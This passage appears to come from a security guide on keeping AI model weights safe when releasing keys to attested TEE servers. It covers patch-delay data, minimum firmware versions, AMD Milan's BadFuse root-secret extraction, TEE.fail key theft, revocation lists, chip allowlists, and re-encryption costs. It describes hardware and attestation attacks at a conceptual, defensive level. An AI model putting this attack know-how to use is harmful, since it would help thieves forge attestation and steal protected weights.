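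A runtime update lets virtual machines keep running, but they started on vulnerable firmware. A hostile operator could have attacked them before installing the update, for example by turning on debug mode. AMD's attestation report lists the launch versions separately, so the broker can apply the minimum to these too and refuse virtual machines that started before the fix. The owner should restart such machines after any flaw that let the host read or change a TEE.

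### How long fixes take to reach servers

The best-known measurement of these delays is from *SGX.Fail*, a 2022 study of attacks on Intel SGX by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues. They downloaded every BIOS update they could find from ASRock, Dell, HP, Lenovo, MSI and Gigabyte, and looked for the microcode that fixed six SGX vulnerabilities. Of roughly 173,000 microcode updates, about 5,300 brought one of these fixes to a particular product for the first time.

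The typical manufacturer took 52 days from public disclosure to release BIOS updates for half its products. HP was fastest at 25 days and Lenovo slowest at 125. These figures are optimistic because the researchers assumed that every product that could get a fix had received it by the end of the survey. The researchers also measured when an update became available for download, and many owners would have installed it later or never.

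The 52-day figure applies best to a customer who runs a few servers from one of these manufacturers and waits for its BIOS updates. It is a poor guide to large clouds, whose operators often design their own boards and control their own firmware. However, cloud operators need to move or stop customers' virtual machines before rebooting each host. Intel acknowledges that cloud providers need time to update a whole fleet and that statuses other than "UpToDate" are relatively common after a recovery.

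The figure also does not apply to updates like recovery 21, which needs no new BIOS. Fixes that do need one can still be delayed for a long time, as AMD's fix for Mior was.

Intel's tables can add a further delay. Van Schaik and colleagues found that processors affected by flaws disclosed on 9 August 2022 still had the best attestation status two months later. Intel had planned the recovery for 7 March 2023 at the latest. After the researchers contacted it, Intel moved the date up to 29 November 2022 for some platforms, but some popular servers and desktops had to wait until January 2023. During such a delay, the owner cannot rely on the status and has to compare version numbers itself.

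### Putting a new minimum into effect

The owner can raise the minimum in five steps.

1. **Find the fixing version for each processor model.** The numbers can differ even for the same flaw. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* covers an attack that makes a memory module appear larger than it is. The fixed SEV firmware has security version 23 on 3rd-generation EPYC processors and 22 on the 4th generation. With a single minimum of 22, the broker would accept vulnerable 3rd-generation machines at version 22, and with 23 it would refuse 4th-generation machines that have the fix.

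A version number may also cover only part of a fix. This fix also needs a new BIOS, and a separate bit in the attestation report shows whether the machine checked its memory at start-up and found no problem. The broker should require both the version and the bit. Newer AMD reports also list the active mitigations, so the broker can tell whether a machine has a mitigation applied or is only running newer firmware.

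2. **Count the machines below that version.** The release log shows each machine's versions at its last key release, which may have been months ago. The owner should ask every server for a new report without releasing a key, and count any that does not answer as vulnerable. Some processors may be too old to pass at all. Once Intel has stopped servicing a product, its newest tables no longer give that product a positive status from the next recovery onwards.

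3. **Update the machines and attest again.** The server's operator does the update, starting with a few machines of each model. If an updated machine still appears old, the operator may need to fetch new certificates, refresh a cached table or, on AMD, raise the reported versions. For one case in which an Intel machine stayed out of date after a recovery, Intel's *Encountered Error* recommends installing the newest BIOS and resetting SGX in the BIOS settings.

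4. **Raise the minimum in the broker's policy.** The policy needs an entry for each processor model and should refuse any model that has none. On Intel, the owner should also set the lowest acceptable evaluation number. AMD's Zen 5 server processors report five version numbers where earlier generations report four, so a rule written for one generation may misread another.

5. **Test that the broker refuses an old machine.** The owner can use a dummy data key, as when testing a stop, and request it from an unpatched machine and an updated one of the same model. Only the updated machine should receive it. On AMD, the operator can instead configure an updated machine to report an older version, which avoids running vulnerable firmware. On Intel, the owner should also give the verifier a valid table from the previous recovery and confirm that it rejects the table.

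Suppose a developer has 120 servers with 5th-generation Xeon processors and 80 with Xeon 6 P-core processors, all using TDX. New reports show that 90 of the 5th-generation servers have module 1.5.24 or later and that 50 of the Xeon 6 servers have 2.0.14 or later. The other 60 do not meet recovery 21. If the developer's verifier uses the default table, it will keep accepting all 60 until February 2027, as long as they meet recovery 20.

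The other 140 servers pass recovery 21 but may still lack the fixes from August 2026, so the developer has to count separately how many still have a module up to version 1.5.28 or 2.0.16.

### Grace periods or strict enforcement

Intel gives operators a grace period because marking a machine "OutOfDate" immediately could cut off many users whose machines have not been updated. This concern is reasonable for consumer software on millions of home computers, but less convincing for model weights, which an owner releases to a known set of servers under a contract that can require prompt updates.

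PowerDVD, a program for playing Blu-ray discs, shows the risk of a permanent grace period. It accepted machines with an out-of-date status, and van Schaik and colleagues expected this to continue because the vendor could hardly require users to keep updating their BIOS. The researchers extracted attestation keys from vulnerable machines and then obtained the keys that decrypt the discs. As with model weights, an attacker could copy and keep the protected files.

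The type of attack should determine the length of any grace period. There should be no grace period if the flaw lets the host read memory or present a false TEE and the operator may be hostile. A few weeks is harmless if the flaw can only crash the server. For flaws between these extremes, an owner might allow days for a runtime update and somewhat longer for a BIOS update, as long as the operator is a provider with much to lose.

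Like a complete stop, strict enforcement affects a running server only when it restarts and requests its key again. In a 200-server fleet where 100 servers lack the fix and 2% of servers restart each day, about 45 of the unpatched servers will have lost their keys after 30 days if the operator updates nothing. If the fix is available, the operator can install it during each restart and lose hardly any capacity.

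Owners who allow a grace period have to write the rule carefully. One of Intel's sample policies for Trust Authority accepts an out-of-date machine for seven months from the date of the machine's own TCB level, not the date of the new recovery. A machine whose level dates from 12 August 2025 therefore passes until 12 March 2026, 30 days after recovery 21. If its level had been only a month old when the recovery appeared, it would have had six months.

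According to a comment in the same sample, the machine must have an acceptable status and also be within the seven months. But the code accepts a machine that meets either condition, which matches Intel's description of the policy. An owner who copies the sample and relies on the comment would expect a stricter rule than the one the broker applies.

Rules based on security advisories have been unreliable too. Intel's samples include one rule that refuses machines to which certain advisories apply, and another that accepts only machines whose advisories are all on an approved list. From November 2024 until a fix released in late 2025, Intel's verification library left some advisories out of its results. In Intel's example, it returned five advisories instead of seven. Either rule could therefore accept a machine that it should have refused. The machine's status and date were correct throughout,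 so an owner should base its policy on the status and version numbers, and use advisories only as additional information.

If some machines need more time to update, it is safer to raise the minimum for everyone and exempt those machines' chips until a fixed date than to keep the old minimum for the whole platform. Under the old minimum, any vulnerable machine of that type can still request keys, including one that an attacker bought for the purpose. With exemptions, the attacker would need one of the exempt chips, unless the attack can forge a chip's identity. The exemptions should expire automatically, so that a server that is never updated stops receiving keys.

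## Excluding machines that no update repairs

Requiring a minimum security version protects the weights only if the vendor's fix raises the version number and machines report that number accurately. Intel and AMD plan no fix for the memory-bus attacks, so the broker has no higher number to require. An attacker who has taken the attestation secret itself can sign a report with any version number, so the broker cannot trust the number. In both cases, the owner has to exclude particular chips or whole processor families.

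### BadFuse and AMD's Milan processors

AMD's third-generation EPYC processors, code-named Milan, were the first to offer SEV-SNP. In May 2026, Shen and Qin showed that someone who controls a Milan server's software but has no physical access to it can extract the root secret from which the chip derives its signing keys. Robert Buhren and colleagues had recovered the same secret in 2021, but they had to tamper with the chip's power supply.

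The attack first uses MilanLaunchy to roll the chip's security processor back to outdated firmware and run the attacker's code on it. BadFuse then recovers the root secret, which AMD stores in fuses inside the chip. The attacker needs administrator control of the host and must be able to replace the firmware in the motherboard's flash memory, which is possible through a server's management controller.

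An attacker who has the root secret can forge valid reports for any firmware version, even one that AMD hasn't released, because AMD's hash chain starts from that secret. A later firmware update does not help, because it doesn't change the secret in the fuses.

Shen and Qin reported BadFuse to AMD on 8 April 2026. Three weeks later, AMD replied that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", since the attacker must first use MilanLaunchy, which exploits a vulnerability that AMD had already disclosed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), a bulletin dated 12 May, does not mention BadFuse. It describes MilanLaunchy as a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that does not work on firmware version MilanPI 1.0.0.3 or later.

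AMD's argument is sound for MilanLaunchy alone. The outdated firmware can sign only as the lowest version, so a broker that requires a minimum version rejects it, and Shen and Qin agree that this mitigation works. But nothing in Milan prevents an attacker from reinstalling the old firmware on an updated server. The attacker can do that once, take the root secret, and sign as the newest version from then on. BadFuse thus lets the attacker forge the version number in the report, on which AMD's mitigation depends.

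BadFuse also needs only a way to run code on the security processor, and MilanLaunchy may not be the only one. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another flaw that could allow this on Milan and later generations, though the attacker needs physical access. AMD released mitigations for it in December 2025.

### Whether to accept Milan at all

Shen and Qin tested EPYC 7413 processors on one motherboard model, but the weaknesses are in Milan's permanent boot code and fuse controller. Shen and Qin have also published source code for the whole attack. An owner should therefore assume that whoever controls the host of any Milan chip can extract the chip's secret.

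If the broker accepts any Milan chip, an attacker can buy one second-hand, extract its secret and request every key that the policy allows for Milan. As with TDX, a list of accepted chips stops this, but it doesn't stop a customer or cloud provider that already runs a listed chip.

Guards and locked racks help less against this attack than against TEE.fail, because an intruder could carry it out over the network. The owner should stop releasing keys for valuable weights to Milan servers that somebody else operates. It might keep a few Milan servers in its own building for less valuable models if it restricts access to the management controllers and investigates every unexplained restart or firmware change, but that is a lot of work for a processor generation that AMD has replaced twice.

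MilanLaunchy does not work on Zen 4 and Zen 5, where the chip also checks the firmware after decrypting it. Shen and Qin did not establish whether those generations have the same weakness in the fuse controller. For now, BadFuse is a reason to exclude Milan but not the newer processors.

### Certificate revocation lists

A vendor that learns of a stolen attestation key can revoke the key's certificate. A certificate revocation list is a file, signed by the issuer, that lists the serial numbers of certificates that verifiers should no longer accept. It also gives the time when the issuer expects to publish the next list.

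TEE.fail built a bot that produced fake attestation reports with a genuine Intel key. Intel responded by updating its revocation lists. It asked everyone who verifies SGX or TDX reports to make sure they had refreshed their list after 2 pm Pacific time on 9 November 2025, 12 days after TEE.fail became public. A verifier with the new list should reject the bot's reports.

The bot came with a sample verification tool that included a copy of the old revocation list. Intel warned that this tool would continue to accept the bot's forged reports. A key broker that has cached the old list would do the same, so revocation takes effect at each broker only when that broker downloads the new list. An owner who has kept one of the forged reports can use it to test whether a broker still accepts it.

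How long a broker may keep a list is a compromise between security and availability. Anjuna's *Attestation verification configuration* describes a product that releases secrets to attested machines. By default, it accepts a stored AMD list for at most 24 hours and rejects all SEV-SNP reports if it has no current list and can't download one. An outage at AMD can therefore stop key release.

The product's administrator can end such an outage by switching off the revocation check for up to a week, and can extend that by repeating the command. The other certificate checks continue, but revoked certificates pass. An attacker who can block the broker's connection to AMD might cause an outage in the hope that the administrator switches off the revocation check. Loading a current revocation list by hand is safer, and sites without internet access have to do this already.

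According to Anjuna's *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment*, the software accepts a revocation list only if the root key for that product line signed it, it has not expired, and it is no older than the list already stored. The last condition matters because a list that predates a revocation can still be validly signed and unexpired.

### Thefts that nobody has reported

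Intel could revoke the TEE.fail key because the researchers had publicly disclosed the compromise, but a thief who wants model weights would keep it secret. The stolen key produces valid reports and the real chip keeps working, so the vendor has no reason to revoke the key.

For example, somebody might extract a key on 1 March, and the vendor might not find out until 1 September. If the vendor publishes a new list on 13 September and the broker downloads it a day later, the thief will have had 197 days to use the key. Downloading the list every hour would shorten that by less than a day.

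The release log sometimes shows signs of a theft, for instance if one chip requests keys from two networks, or requests them while its server is switched off. But a thief who makes a single request through the customer's network may leave no such signs. Intel accepts reports of suspected misuse through its product security team, and NVIDIA's device certificate site has a page for reporting a compromise.

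Buyers of used processors also face the risk that somebody could have attacked a processor months or years before its installation and could use the key later. Elod raised this problem in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a question on Intel's forum. The PCK is the key that certifies a processor's attestation keys. Elod asked which recovery procedures Intel supports, how long they take, and whether a physical audit followed by locking the machine away would ensure that nobody had taken the key beforehand. Nobody had replied by 29 November 2025.

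Installing a lock protects the machine only from then on. An audit is also unlikely to show whether someone tampered with the machine earlier, because a previous owner can remove an interposer before selling the server.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* suggests a factory reset of SGX as a partial remedy. The reset gives the platform a new instance identifier, so statements that an operator signed about the old one no longer apply. A broker that requires such a statement will refuse a report forged under the old identity, but one that checks only Intel's certificates is not protected, because the reset does not by itself revoke the old certificate. Buyers should therefore reset a processor before recording its identifier, and avoid used processors for their most valuable models.

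### Revoking a single AMD or NVIDIA chip

AMD publishes one revocation list for each product line, but its certificates make it hard to revoke a single chip. AMD's specification gives every chip's certificate the serial number zero. Revocation lists identify certificates by issuer and serial number, so an entry for zero would match every chip in the line. Anjuna's documentation mentions revoked chip keys, but AMD's specification does not explain how AMD would revoke just one.

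AMD creates each certificate on request, so it could refuse to issue new ones for a stolen key. That would not invalidate the certificates it had already issued, which last seven years. AMD could also revoke the intermediate key that signs the certificates, but this would exclude every chip in the product line.

In practice, the owner has to keep its own list of refused AMD chips. The certificate contains the chip's identifier, which is 64 bytes long on Milan and fourth-generation Genoa, and 8 bytes long on fifth-generation Turin. The broker should read the identifier from the certificate, because AMD has signed it there.

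An owner can't exclude individual chips if a cloud provider uses AMD's alternative signing key. According to AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023), this key is unique to a provider and firmware version, and its certificate names the provider instead of the chip and has a serial number of zero. A thief with this key could pose as any of the provider's machines with the same product line and firmware version, and refusing the key would exclude all of them. An owner who wants to exclude individual chips should require reports signed with the chip's own key.

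NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes an online service that lets verifiers check a device certificate. The service returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown", and the response in the documentation's example is valid for one day. The example command doesn't verify the response's signature and omits the nonce that would show the response is fresh. The command is fine for checking a certificate by hand, but a broker needs both protections.

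If a GPU's certificate chain has been revoked, NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using the device or software and obtain a replacement. The operator therefore loses that GPU's capacity until the replacement arrives.

A local verifier still depends on NVIDIA because, as Intel explains, it gets certificate status from NVIDIA's service. For isolated sites, NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* offers software that stores the service's responses on site. Like Intel's lists, these stored responses can be out of date.

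### Exclusion without waiting for the vendor

The owner can also decide for itself which machines to trust, using four measures that work best in combination:

| Measure | What it establishes | What defeats it | Capacity lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip allowlist | The signing key belongs to a chip the owner has recorded | A key stolen from a listed chip, or an insider who adds a chip | New and repaired servers until somebody records them |
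| Location or ownership proof | A named operator or witness vouches for the chip | A key stolen from an endorsed chip, a stolen endorsement key, or an insider at the site | All machines whose operator offers no proof |
| Custody record | Who has had access to the machine, and when | A false entry, or a theft before the record began | Machines with gaps in their history |
| Retiring a family | The report comes from a different family | A break of the families that remain | Every server in the family |

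#### Chip allowlists

An allowlist makes a stolen key useless unless it came from one of the owner's listed chips. Blocking only the chips known to be compromised is much weaker, because the owner must first find out about each theft.

Staff should record the chips' identifiers directly from the hardware when they install the servers, with two people present. They should not compile the list from the release log after a compromise, because the log may already contain the attacker's chip. The owner should also require a second person to approve later additions. Otherwise, one administrator could add a chip of their own.

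The list must be updated whenever a processor is replaced or an Intel platform is factory reset, because both create a new identifier. If a fleet of 200 servers has two processors replaced in a month and each waits a day for approval, the lost capacity is negligible. On rented servers, the model's owner depends on the provider for the identifiers, and a virtual machine that moves to an unlisted host will not get its key.

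A draft from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes data centre hardware designs, would use certificates as the allowlist. Contributors from AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Broadcom propose that an operator check a device against the vendor's certificate once, on delivery, and then issue its own certificate for the device. Verifiers would accept only the operator's certificates, so a later compromise of the vendor's signing keys would not affect devices already in service.

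The draft also addresses Elod's problem. On some devices, the new owner can program random data into fuses on arrival, and the device derives a new identity key from this data and its original secret. Somebody who stole only the original secret in the supply chain could not calculate the new key. However, the draft is unfinished, and its section on confidential computing is empty. It also leaves revocation out of scope and does not protect against theft after delivery.

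#### Proof of location and ownership

Location proofs are meant to show that a machine is in a building where attaching an interposer would be hard. The available schemes mostly establish who operates the machine, so the owner has to infer the building's security from that.

*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes Intel's version, a signed statement that a particular SGX or TDX platform belongs to a named owner. A cloud provider would sign one for each of its platforms, and the broker would match it to the identifier in the attestation report. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says that Intel had not yet released the software for this and that nobody had announced an equivalent for SEV-SNP.

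The same article compares the large clouds:

- On Azure, confidential virtual machines have a virtual security chip whose certificate leads to Microsoft, which shows that the machine runs in Azure.
- On AWS, Nitro attestation documents carry AWS's own signature, but Nitro does not encrypt memory as Intel's and AMD's TEEs do.
- On Google Cloud, nothing in a TDX or SEV-SNP report shows that the machine belongs to Google, although Google does sign the attestation tokens of Confidential Space, its managed service for containers.

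Azure signs part of each SEV-SNP machine's launch data, and the attestation report contains a hash of the public key for that signature. Anjuna's software uses the hash to recognise Azure machines. The check works while the AMD report is trustworthy, but somebody with a stolen AMD attestation key can write the same hash into a forged report. Proof of a machine's location adds protection against a stolen key only if the attacker would also need to forge a separate signature.

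Even a separate signature leaves a gap, because Intel's endorsement identifies the chip but not where the latest report was signed. If an insider extracts the key from an endorsed chip, an accomplice can sign reports anywhere and attach the genuine endorsement. Anyone who steals the operator's endorsement key can also vouch for chips that were never in the operator's data centres.

Flashbots' proposal introduced Proof of Cloud, which relies on witnesses instead of the operator's signature. At its first level, people check that a specific provider controls specific hardware. This does not depend on the operator's honesty alone, but someone has to check every processor, which would be slow for thousands of servers. The project has also described cryptographic checks and continuous monitoring, but had deployed neither when the article appeared.

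A provider may also have to act against its customer. The article, by someone who works at Ritual, a company that builds on TEEs, cites US national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to disclose the demand. The US government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. He suspects that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of the processors they sell, and that a government could demand those keys too.

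AMD's certificate service makes this plausible for its chips. To issue a certificate for any chip and firmware version on request, AMD must be able to work out the matching public key, so it probably holds the chip's secret or something equivalent. No location proof protects against an order served on both the chip vendor and the cloud provider. An owner worried about one country's authorities would have to keep the weights outside their reach.

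How much capacity an owner loses by requiring proof of location depends on where the servers are. The owner loses none on a cloud that supplies the proof, but may lose every server at a smaller hosting company. The article reports finding no operator endorsement at OVH or OpenMetal, two such companies.

#### Custody records

A custody record lists everyone who has held or opened a machine since it left the factory, along with its delivery checks, seal numbers and maintenance visits. It can justify putting a chip on the allowlist, and it narrows the search if a key turns out to be stolen. The TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes once the equipment is in place, so an entry such as "technician on site, 40 minutes, alone" is enough reason to suspect a chip.

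A dishonest technician can falsify the record by writing down a routine memory replacement and fitting an interposer instead. Having two people present and camera footage that neither can delete makes this harder. The record also doesn't help against BadFuse if the attacker worked over the network, so for Milan it should include firmware changes and restarts.

#### Retiring a processor family

Of the four measures, only retiring a chip family still works after an attacker has stolen the key of a listed, endorsed and well-documented chip. AMD's certificates make this simple because each main product line has its own root key. A broker that stops trusting Milan's root certificate refuses every Milan report, real or forged. The attacker cannot present a Milan key as a Genoa key, because Genoa's certificates lead to a different root. Siena, a fourth-generation variant, shares Genoa's root, so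 removing that root would exclude both.

An owner can avoid BadFuse by moving to newer AMD processors. TEE.fail applies to every TDX-capable processor that Intel has shipped since the fourth-generation Xeon, so moving to a different one does not help. Moving to AMD would avoid the known theft of Intel's attestation keys, but Zen 5 servers also leak secrets to an interposer. Against physical attacks, an owner is usually better off keeping the hardware and releasing keys only to listed chips in buildings it trusts.

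Excluding machines can greatly reduce capacity. Suppose a developer has 200 AMD servers and needs 160 to meet demand. If it excludes the 50 that use Milan, and 12 newer ones because it bought them second-hand, 138 remain, which is 22 too few. BadFuse doesn't damage the GPUs, so the developer may be able to move them into new host servers. The Milan servers can still do work that doesn't involve the weights.

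If the developer cannot replace 22 servers quickly, the second-hand machines are better to readmit temporarily than the Milan servers. Nobody has shown that the second-hand machines' keys have been stolen, and the developer can limit these machines to a less valuable model with its own data key. Readmitting the Milan servers would restore a platform for which anyone can download a working attack.

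## Replacing the keys and re-encrypting the weights

Excluding vulnerable machines does not stop an attacker from using a data key they already have. Rewrapping a data key takes a fraction of a second at any file size, whereas re-encrypting a large archive of checkpoints can take days and cost more than $100,000. The owner should therefore first work out, based on what leaked, which keys to replace and whether to re-encrypt the weights.

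### Which replacement fits which leak

| What the attacker may have | What the owner should do |
|---|---|
| No key | Nothing beyond the usual rotation schedule |
| Permission to use the master key | Withdraw the permission, rewrap the data keys under a new master key, and re-encrypt any file whose data key the attacker may have unwrapped |
| A copy of the master key, but no wrapped data keys | Rewrap the data keys under a new master key and delete the old wrapped copies |
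| A copy of the master key and the wrapped data keys | Re-encrypt the files |
| A data key | Re-encrypt the file |

Breaking a TEE usually leaks a data key. In the earlier example, if an attacker could have read memory on platform X, the files under K1, K3 and K4 need new data keys. K5 needs replacing only if a false TEE obtained it.

Once the owner withdraws an attacker's permission to use the master key, any wrapped keys the attacker saved are useless. Rewrapping the data keys under a new master key is still sensible because the old one may have other users nobody remembers, and the new one starts with a short list of users. The service's log should show which data keys the attacker unwrapped. If the log records only that somebody used the master key, the owner has to assume that the attacker unwrapped every data key.

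Attackers can usually copy the master key itself only if the key service exports it to approved machines, as in Microsoft's example, or runs in a TEE that somebody breaks. If they have copied it, the owner needs to know whether they also have the wrapped data keys. These are often stored beside the encrypted file, so an attacker who copied the storage bucket probably has both and can use the master key to unwrap the data keys on their own computer. Rewrapping the data keys has no effect on copies the attacker has saved. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), a draft revision of the standard US guidance, applies the same reasoning to algorithms that turn out to be weak. If a key was sent wrapped with such an algorithm, it may count as compromised, since an adversary could have stored it until the wrapping could be broken.

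### What automatic rotation leaves unchanged

Cloud providers offer automatic rotation of master keys. On AWS, this adds new key material to a master key, by default once a year, and the service uses that material for wrapping from then on. According to AWS's *Rotate Amazon KMS keys*, rotation doesn't change the existing data keys, which encrypt the files, or re-encrypt any data, and it "will not mitigate the effect of a compromised data key".

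AWS keeps all the key material it has generated for a master key until the owner deletes the whole key, so the owner can't retire a single old version. Importing the key material doesn't solve this, because deleting any piece of imported material makes the entire master key unusable. To stop depending on old material, the owner has to create a separate master key and rewrap the data keys under it.

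AWS deliberately built rotation this way, arguing that master keys never leave its hardware modules in readable form, so old versions are as safe as new ones and forcing customers to re-encrypt would gain them little. This is convincing for master keys, but a data key has to leave the key service before a server can use it, and a broken TEE on that server exposes it.

Rotation on Google Cloud also creates a new key version without re-encrypting data or disabling the old version, according to Google Cloud's *Key rotation*. The Firestore database rewraps existing data keys under the new version, according to Google Cloud's *CMEK key rotation*, but Cloud Storage, where an owner would normally keep weights, leaves each stored object on its original version. AWS does the same with disk volumes and their snapshots. *Akeso* (Gloudemans, Niroula and colleagues, 2025) criticises current rotation methods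 because anyone with a stolen key can keep reading existing objects indefinitely.

The word "re-encrypt" can also mislead. Google Cloud's *Re-encrypting data* advises customers who suspect unauthorised use of a key to decrypt the data with the old key version, encrypt it with the new one, and then disable or destroy the old version. With envelope encryption, the key service handles only the data key, so an owner who follows these steps literally rewraps the data key and leaves the weight file unchanged.

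Google's advice on timing is also inconsistent. Its page on rotation recommends disabling a suspect key version as soon as possible, but the owner needs that version to unwrap the old data key before re-encrypting the file. The owner can immediately withdraw permission to use the key from every account except the one that runs the re-encryption, then disable the version when the job is done. NIST says that organisations should not encrypt anything new with a compromised key, but may keep using it to decrypt existing data if the people involved know the risks.

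### Rewrapping in practice

In January 2026, AWS introduced a way to rewrap the data keys of files in its S3 storage service without moving the files (*Change the server-side encryption type of Amazon S3 objects*, 2026). The operation typically takes milliseconds whatever the size of the file, according to AWS's *Updating server-side encryption for existing data*. It also leaves the file's checksum unchanged, so the owner can easily confirm that the contents are the same. AWS charges for it like an ordinary write request, so rewrapping the keys for an archive of 7 million files would cost about $35 at an assumed half a cent per thousand requests, plus any fees for the key service. A single batch job can cover up to 20 billion files, according to AWS's *Update object encryption*.

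Some keys can remain wrapped under the old master key. If a bucket keeps earlier versions of its files, a request changes only the current version unless the owner specifies another. Copies in a replica bucket need their own requests. The operation also fails on files under Object Lock, a setting that stops anyone from deleting or overwriting a file for a fixed period. If the lock is in its strictest mode, the owner has to wait for that period to end before the operation can succeed.

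S3's feature rewraps only the key to the encryption that S3 adds to stored files. An owner who releases weights through a key broker encrypts them before uploading, so the stored file also has an inner layer of encryption. The owner has to rewrap that layer's data key separately, through its own key service.

During a rewrap, some keys depend on the old master key and some on the new one. According to HashiCorp, an administrator replacing the root key in Boundary first labels the existing root key "previous-root", then adds the new one and restarts the service. New projects use the new root key immediately, while existing projects stay on the old one until the administrator rotates each project's keys with the "rewrap" option. The administrator can safely remove the old root key from the configuration only after doing this for every project, because removing it earlier locks the service out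 of the remaining projects.

### When re-encryption still protects the weights

Whether re-encryption helps depends on whether the attacker has the data key and whether the attacker has the encrypted file.

| | Attacker lacks the encrypted file | Attacker has the encrypted file |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker lacks the data key** | The weights are safe, and the owner need not replace anything | The weights are safe while the old data key stays secret, and re-encryption allows the owner to destroy that key |
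| **Attacker has the data key** | Re-encryption protects the weights if the owner removes every old file before the attacker reaches one | The attacker can already decrypt the weights, and re-encryption changes nothing |

NIST's draft also makes access to the encrypted file the deciding factor when an algorithm has weakened. If unauthorised people could ever have obtained the encrypted data, the draft treats that data as suspect, even if its owner later re-encrypted it. Data that was never exposed in this way may still be safe.

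If an attacker has the encrypted file but no key, re-encrypting the weights is still worthwhile but can wait until it is convenient. The attacker can keep the file for years in the hope that a later compromise reveals the old data key. Once the owner re-encrypts the weights and destroys every copy of the old key, a leak from a server can reveal only the new key, which does not open the attacker's file.

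Re-encryption is worthwhile when an attacker has the key but not the file. A 32-byte data key is short enough to write on a piece of paper as 64 characters, while a 2 TB weight file is 62.5 billion times larger. Sending the key through a hidden channel that carries one megabit per second would take less than a millisecond, and sending the file would take about 185 days. An intruder on a network that limits or monitors outgoing traffic may therefore be able to take the key but not the file.

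Similarly, an attacker with a forged attestation report can get the key from the broker over the internet, but the encrypted weights may be in a storage bucket that the attacker has no permission to read. The read permissions on the encrypted file matter little for secrecy before the platform is broken, but afterwards they may be all that protects the weights.

Re-encryption can't protect the weights from a customer that runs the servers on its own premises, because the customer can keep a copy of the old file. It can still protect them from a thief who stole the key at one site and hopes to find the file at another, but only if the other site deletes its old file. The developer has to take the customer's word that the file was deleted.

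A stolen data key also allows forgery. NIST points out that an attacker can use a compromised key to encrypt information of their choosing. An attacker with the key and write access to the storage could replace the weights with an altered model whose authentication tags would all be valid. The owner should therefore compare the decrypted weights with a hash recorded before the compromise and stored where the attacker could not change it. Otherwise, the re-encryption job could encrypt the attacker's model with the new key.

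### How long re-encryption takes

A re-encryption job reads the old file, decrypts it, encrypts it again and writes the new file. If the job does all of this at once on successive segments, the slowest step sets the pace:

*T* = *S* ÷ min(*r*, *c*, *w*)

Here *S* is the size of the file, *r* the reading speed, *c* the speed of decrypting and encrypting together, and *w* the writing speed. If the slowest step runs at 5 GB/s, a 2 TB file takes 400 seconds, or about 7 minutes. Finishing each step for the whole file before starting the next would instead take *S*/*r* + *S*/*c* + *S*/*w*, which is 20 minutes if each step runs at 5 GB/s.

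With *n* parallel streams of speed *v*, the time falls to *S* ÷ min(*n* × *v*, *B*), where *B* is the maximum rate at which the storage system can read and write the data. Sending the new file to another site takes *S* divided by the connection speed. A 10 Gbit/s link carries 1.25 GB/s, so 2 TB takes about 27 minutes.

Re-encrypting checkpoints takes much longer. A model with one trillion parameters takes up 2 TB at 2 bytes per parameter. To resume training, the developer may also need a more precise copy of each parameter and two running values from the optimizer, at 4 bytes each. This brings a full checkpoint to 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 TB. An archive of 500 such checkpoints takes up 7 PB.

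The table includes two of the earlier designs, one with a separate encrypted version for each site and one with a separate encrypted version for each server. It uses round, illustrative prices of $0.02 per GB per month for storage and $0.05 for each GB that leaves the cloud provider's network. An owner should substitute the prices in its own contract.

| What the owner re-encrypts | Size | One stream at 5 GB/s | 100 streams | Sending it over one 10 Gbit/s link | Second copy for a month | Egress fees |
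|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model file | 2 TB | 7 minutes | 4 seconds | 27 minutes | $40 | $100 |
| Ten site versions | 20 TB | 67 minutes | 40 seconds | 4.4 hours | $400 | $1,000 |
| 200 server versions | 400 TB | 22 hours | 13 minutes | 3.7 days | $8,000 | $20,000 |
| 500 checkpoints | 7 PB | 16 days | 3.9 hours | 65 days | $140,000 | $350,000 |

The 100-stream figures require storage that can read and write 500 GB/s at the same time. At only 50 GB/s, re-encrypting the archive takes 39 hours, no matter how many machines the owner adds.

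To verify each new file, the owner has to read it back, decrypt it and compute its hash. This roughly doubles the processing time if it runs at the same speed as re-encryption. For a 2 TB file, re-encryption takes 400 seconds, verification another 400 and transfer to one site 1,600, for a total of 40 minutes. Sending the file to ten sites through a single 10 Gbit/s link takes 4.4 hours. A site with its own safe machine can avoid the transfer by re-encrypting its copy locally.

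A running server doesn't need the new file or key until it restarts. If 20 servers at a site restart together and load from shared storage at 5 GB/s, reading the combined 40 TB takes more than two hours, so staggering the restarts is better.

For a model in service, all this is cheap. An owner who suspects that a data key has leaked should re-encrypt the file, because determining whether the leak was real would take longer. The archive is more expensive to re-encrypt. Keeping a second copy of all 7 PB for a month costs $140,000, and moving the archive out of the cloud to re-encrypt it elsewhere costs more than twice as much. The owner can avoid the egress fees by running the job in the region where the files are stored. If it re-encrypts 100 checkpoints at a time and deletes the old copies before starting the next batch, it needs only 1.4 PB of extra space.

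Files in archive storage classes may add fees and delays. S3 can rewrap their data keys without restoring the files, but a re-encryption job reads every byte, so it must restore the files first.

### Which files to re-encrypt first

The first step is to restrict who can read the old files. This takes minutes, while re-encryption takes hours or days, and it may be enough to keep the files away from a thief who already has the key.

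When re-encrypting files whose keys may have leaked, the owner should start with the most valuable weights that outsiders are most likely to reach. For example, a current model stored on several companies' file servers comes before an old checkpoint in a private bucket. If a file is stored only on the suspected thief's premises, re-encrypting it can wait, because that thief already has it.

Much of the archive may not need re-encryption. NIST recommends limiting each data key to something as small as a single file. An owner who gave every checkpoint its own key can use the release log to find the checkpoints that reached an affected machine and re-encrypt only those. Three checkpoints total 42 TB, which one stream can process in 2 hours and 20 minutes. If one key encrypted the whole archive, the owner has to re-encrypt all 7 PB.

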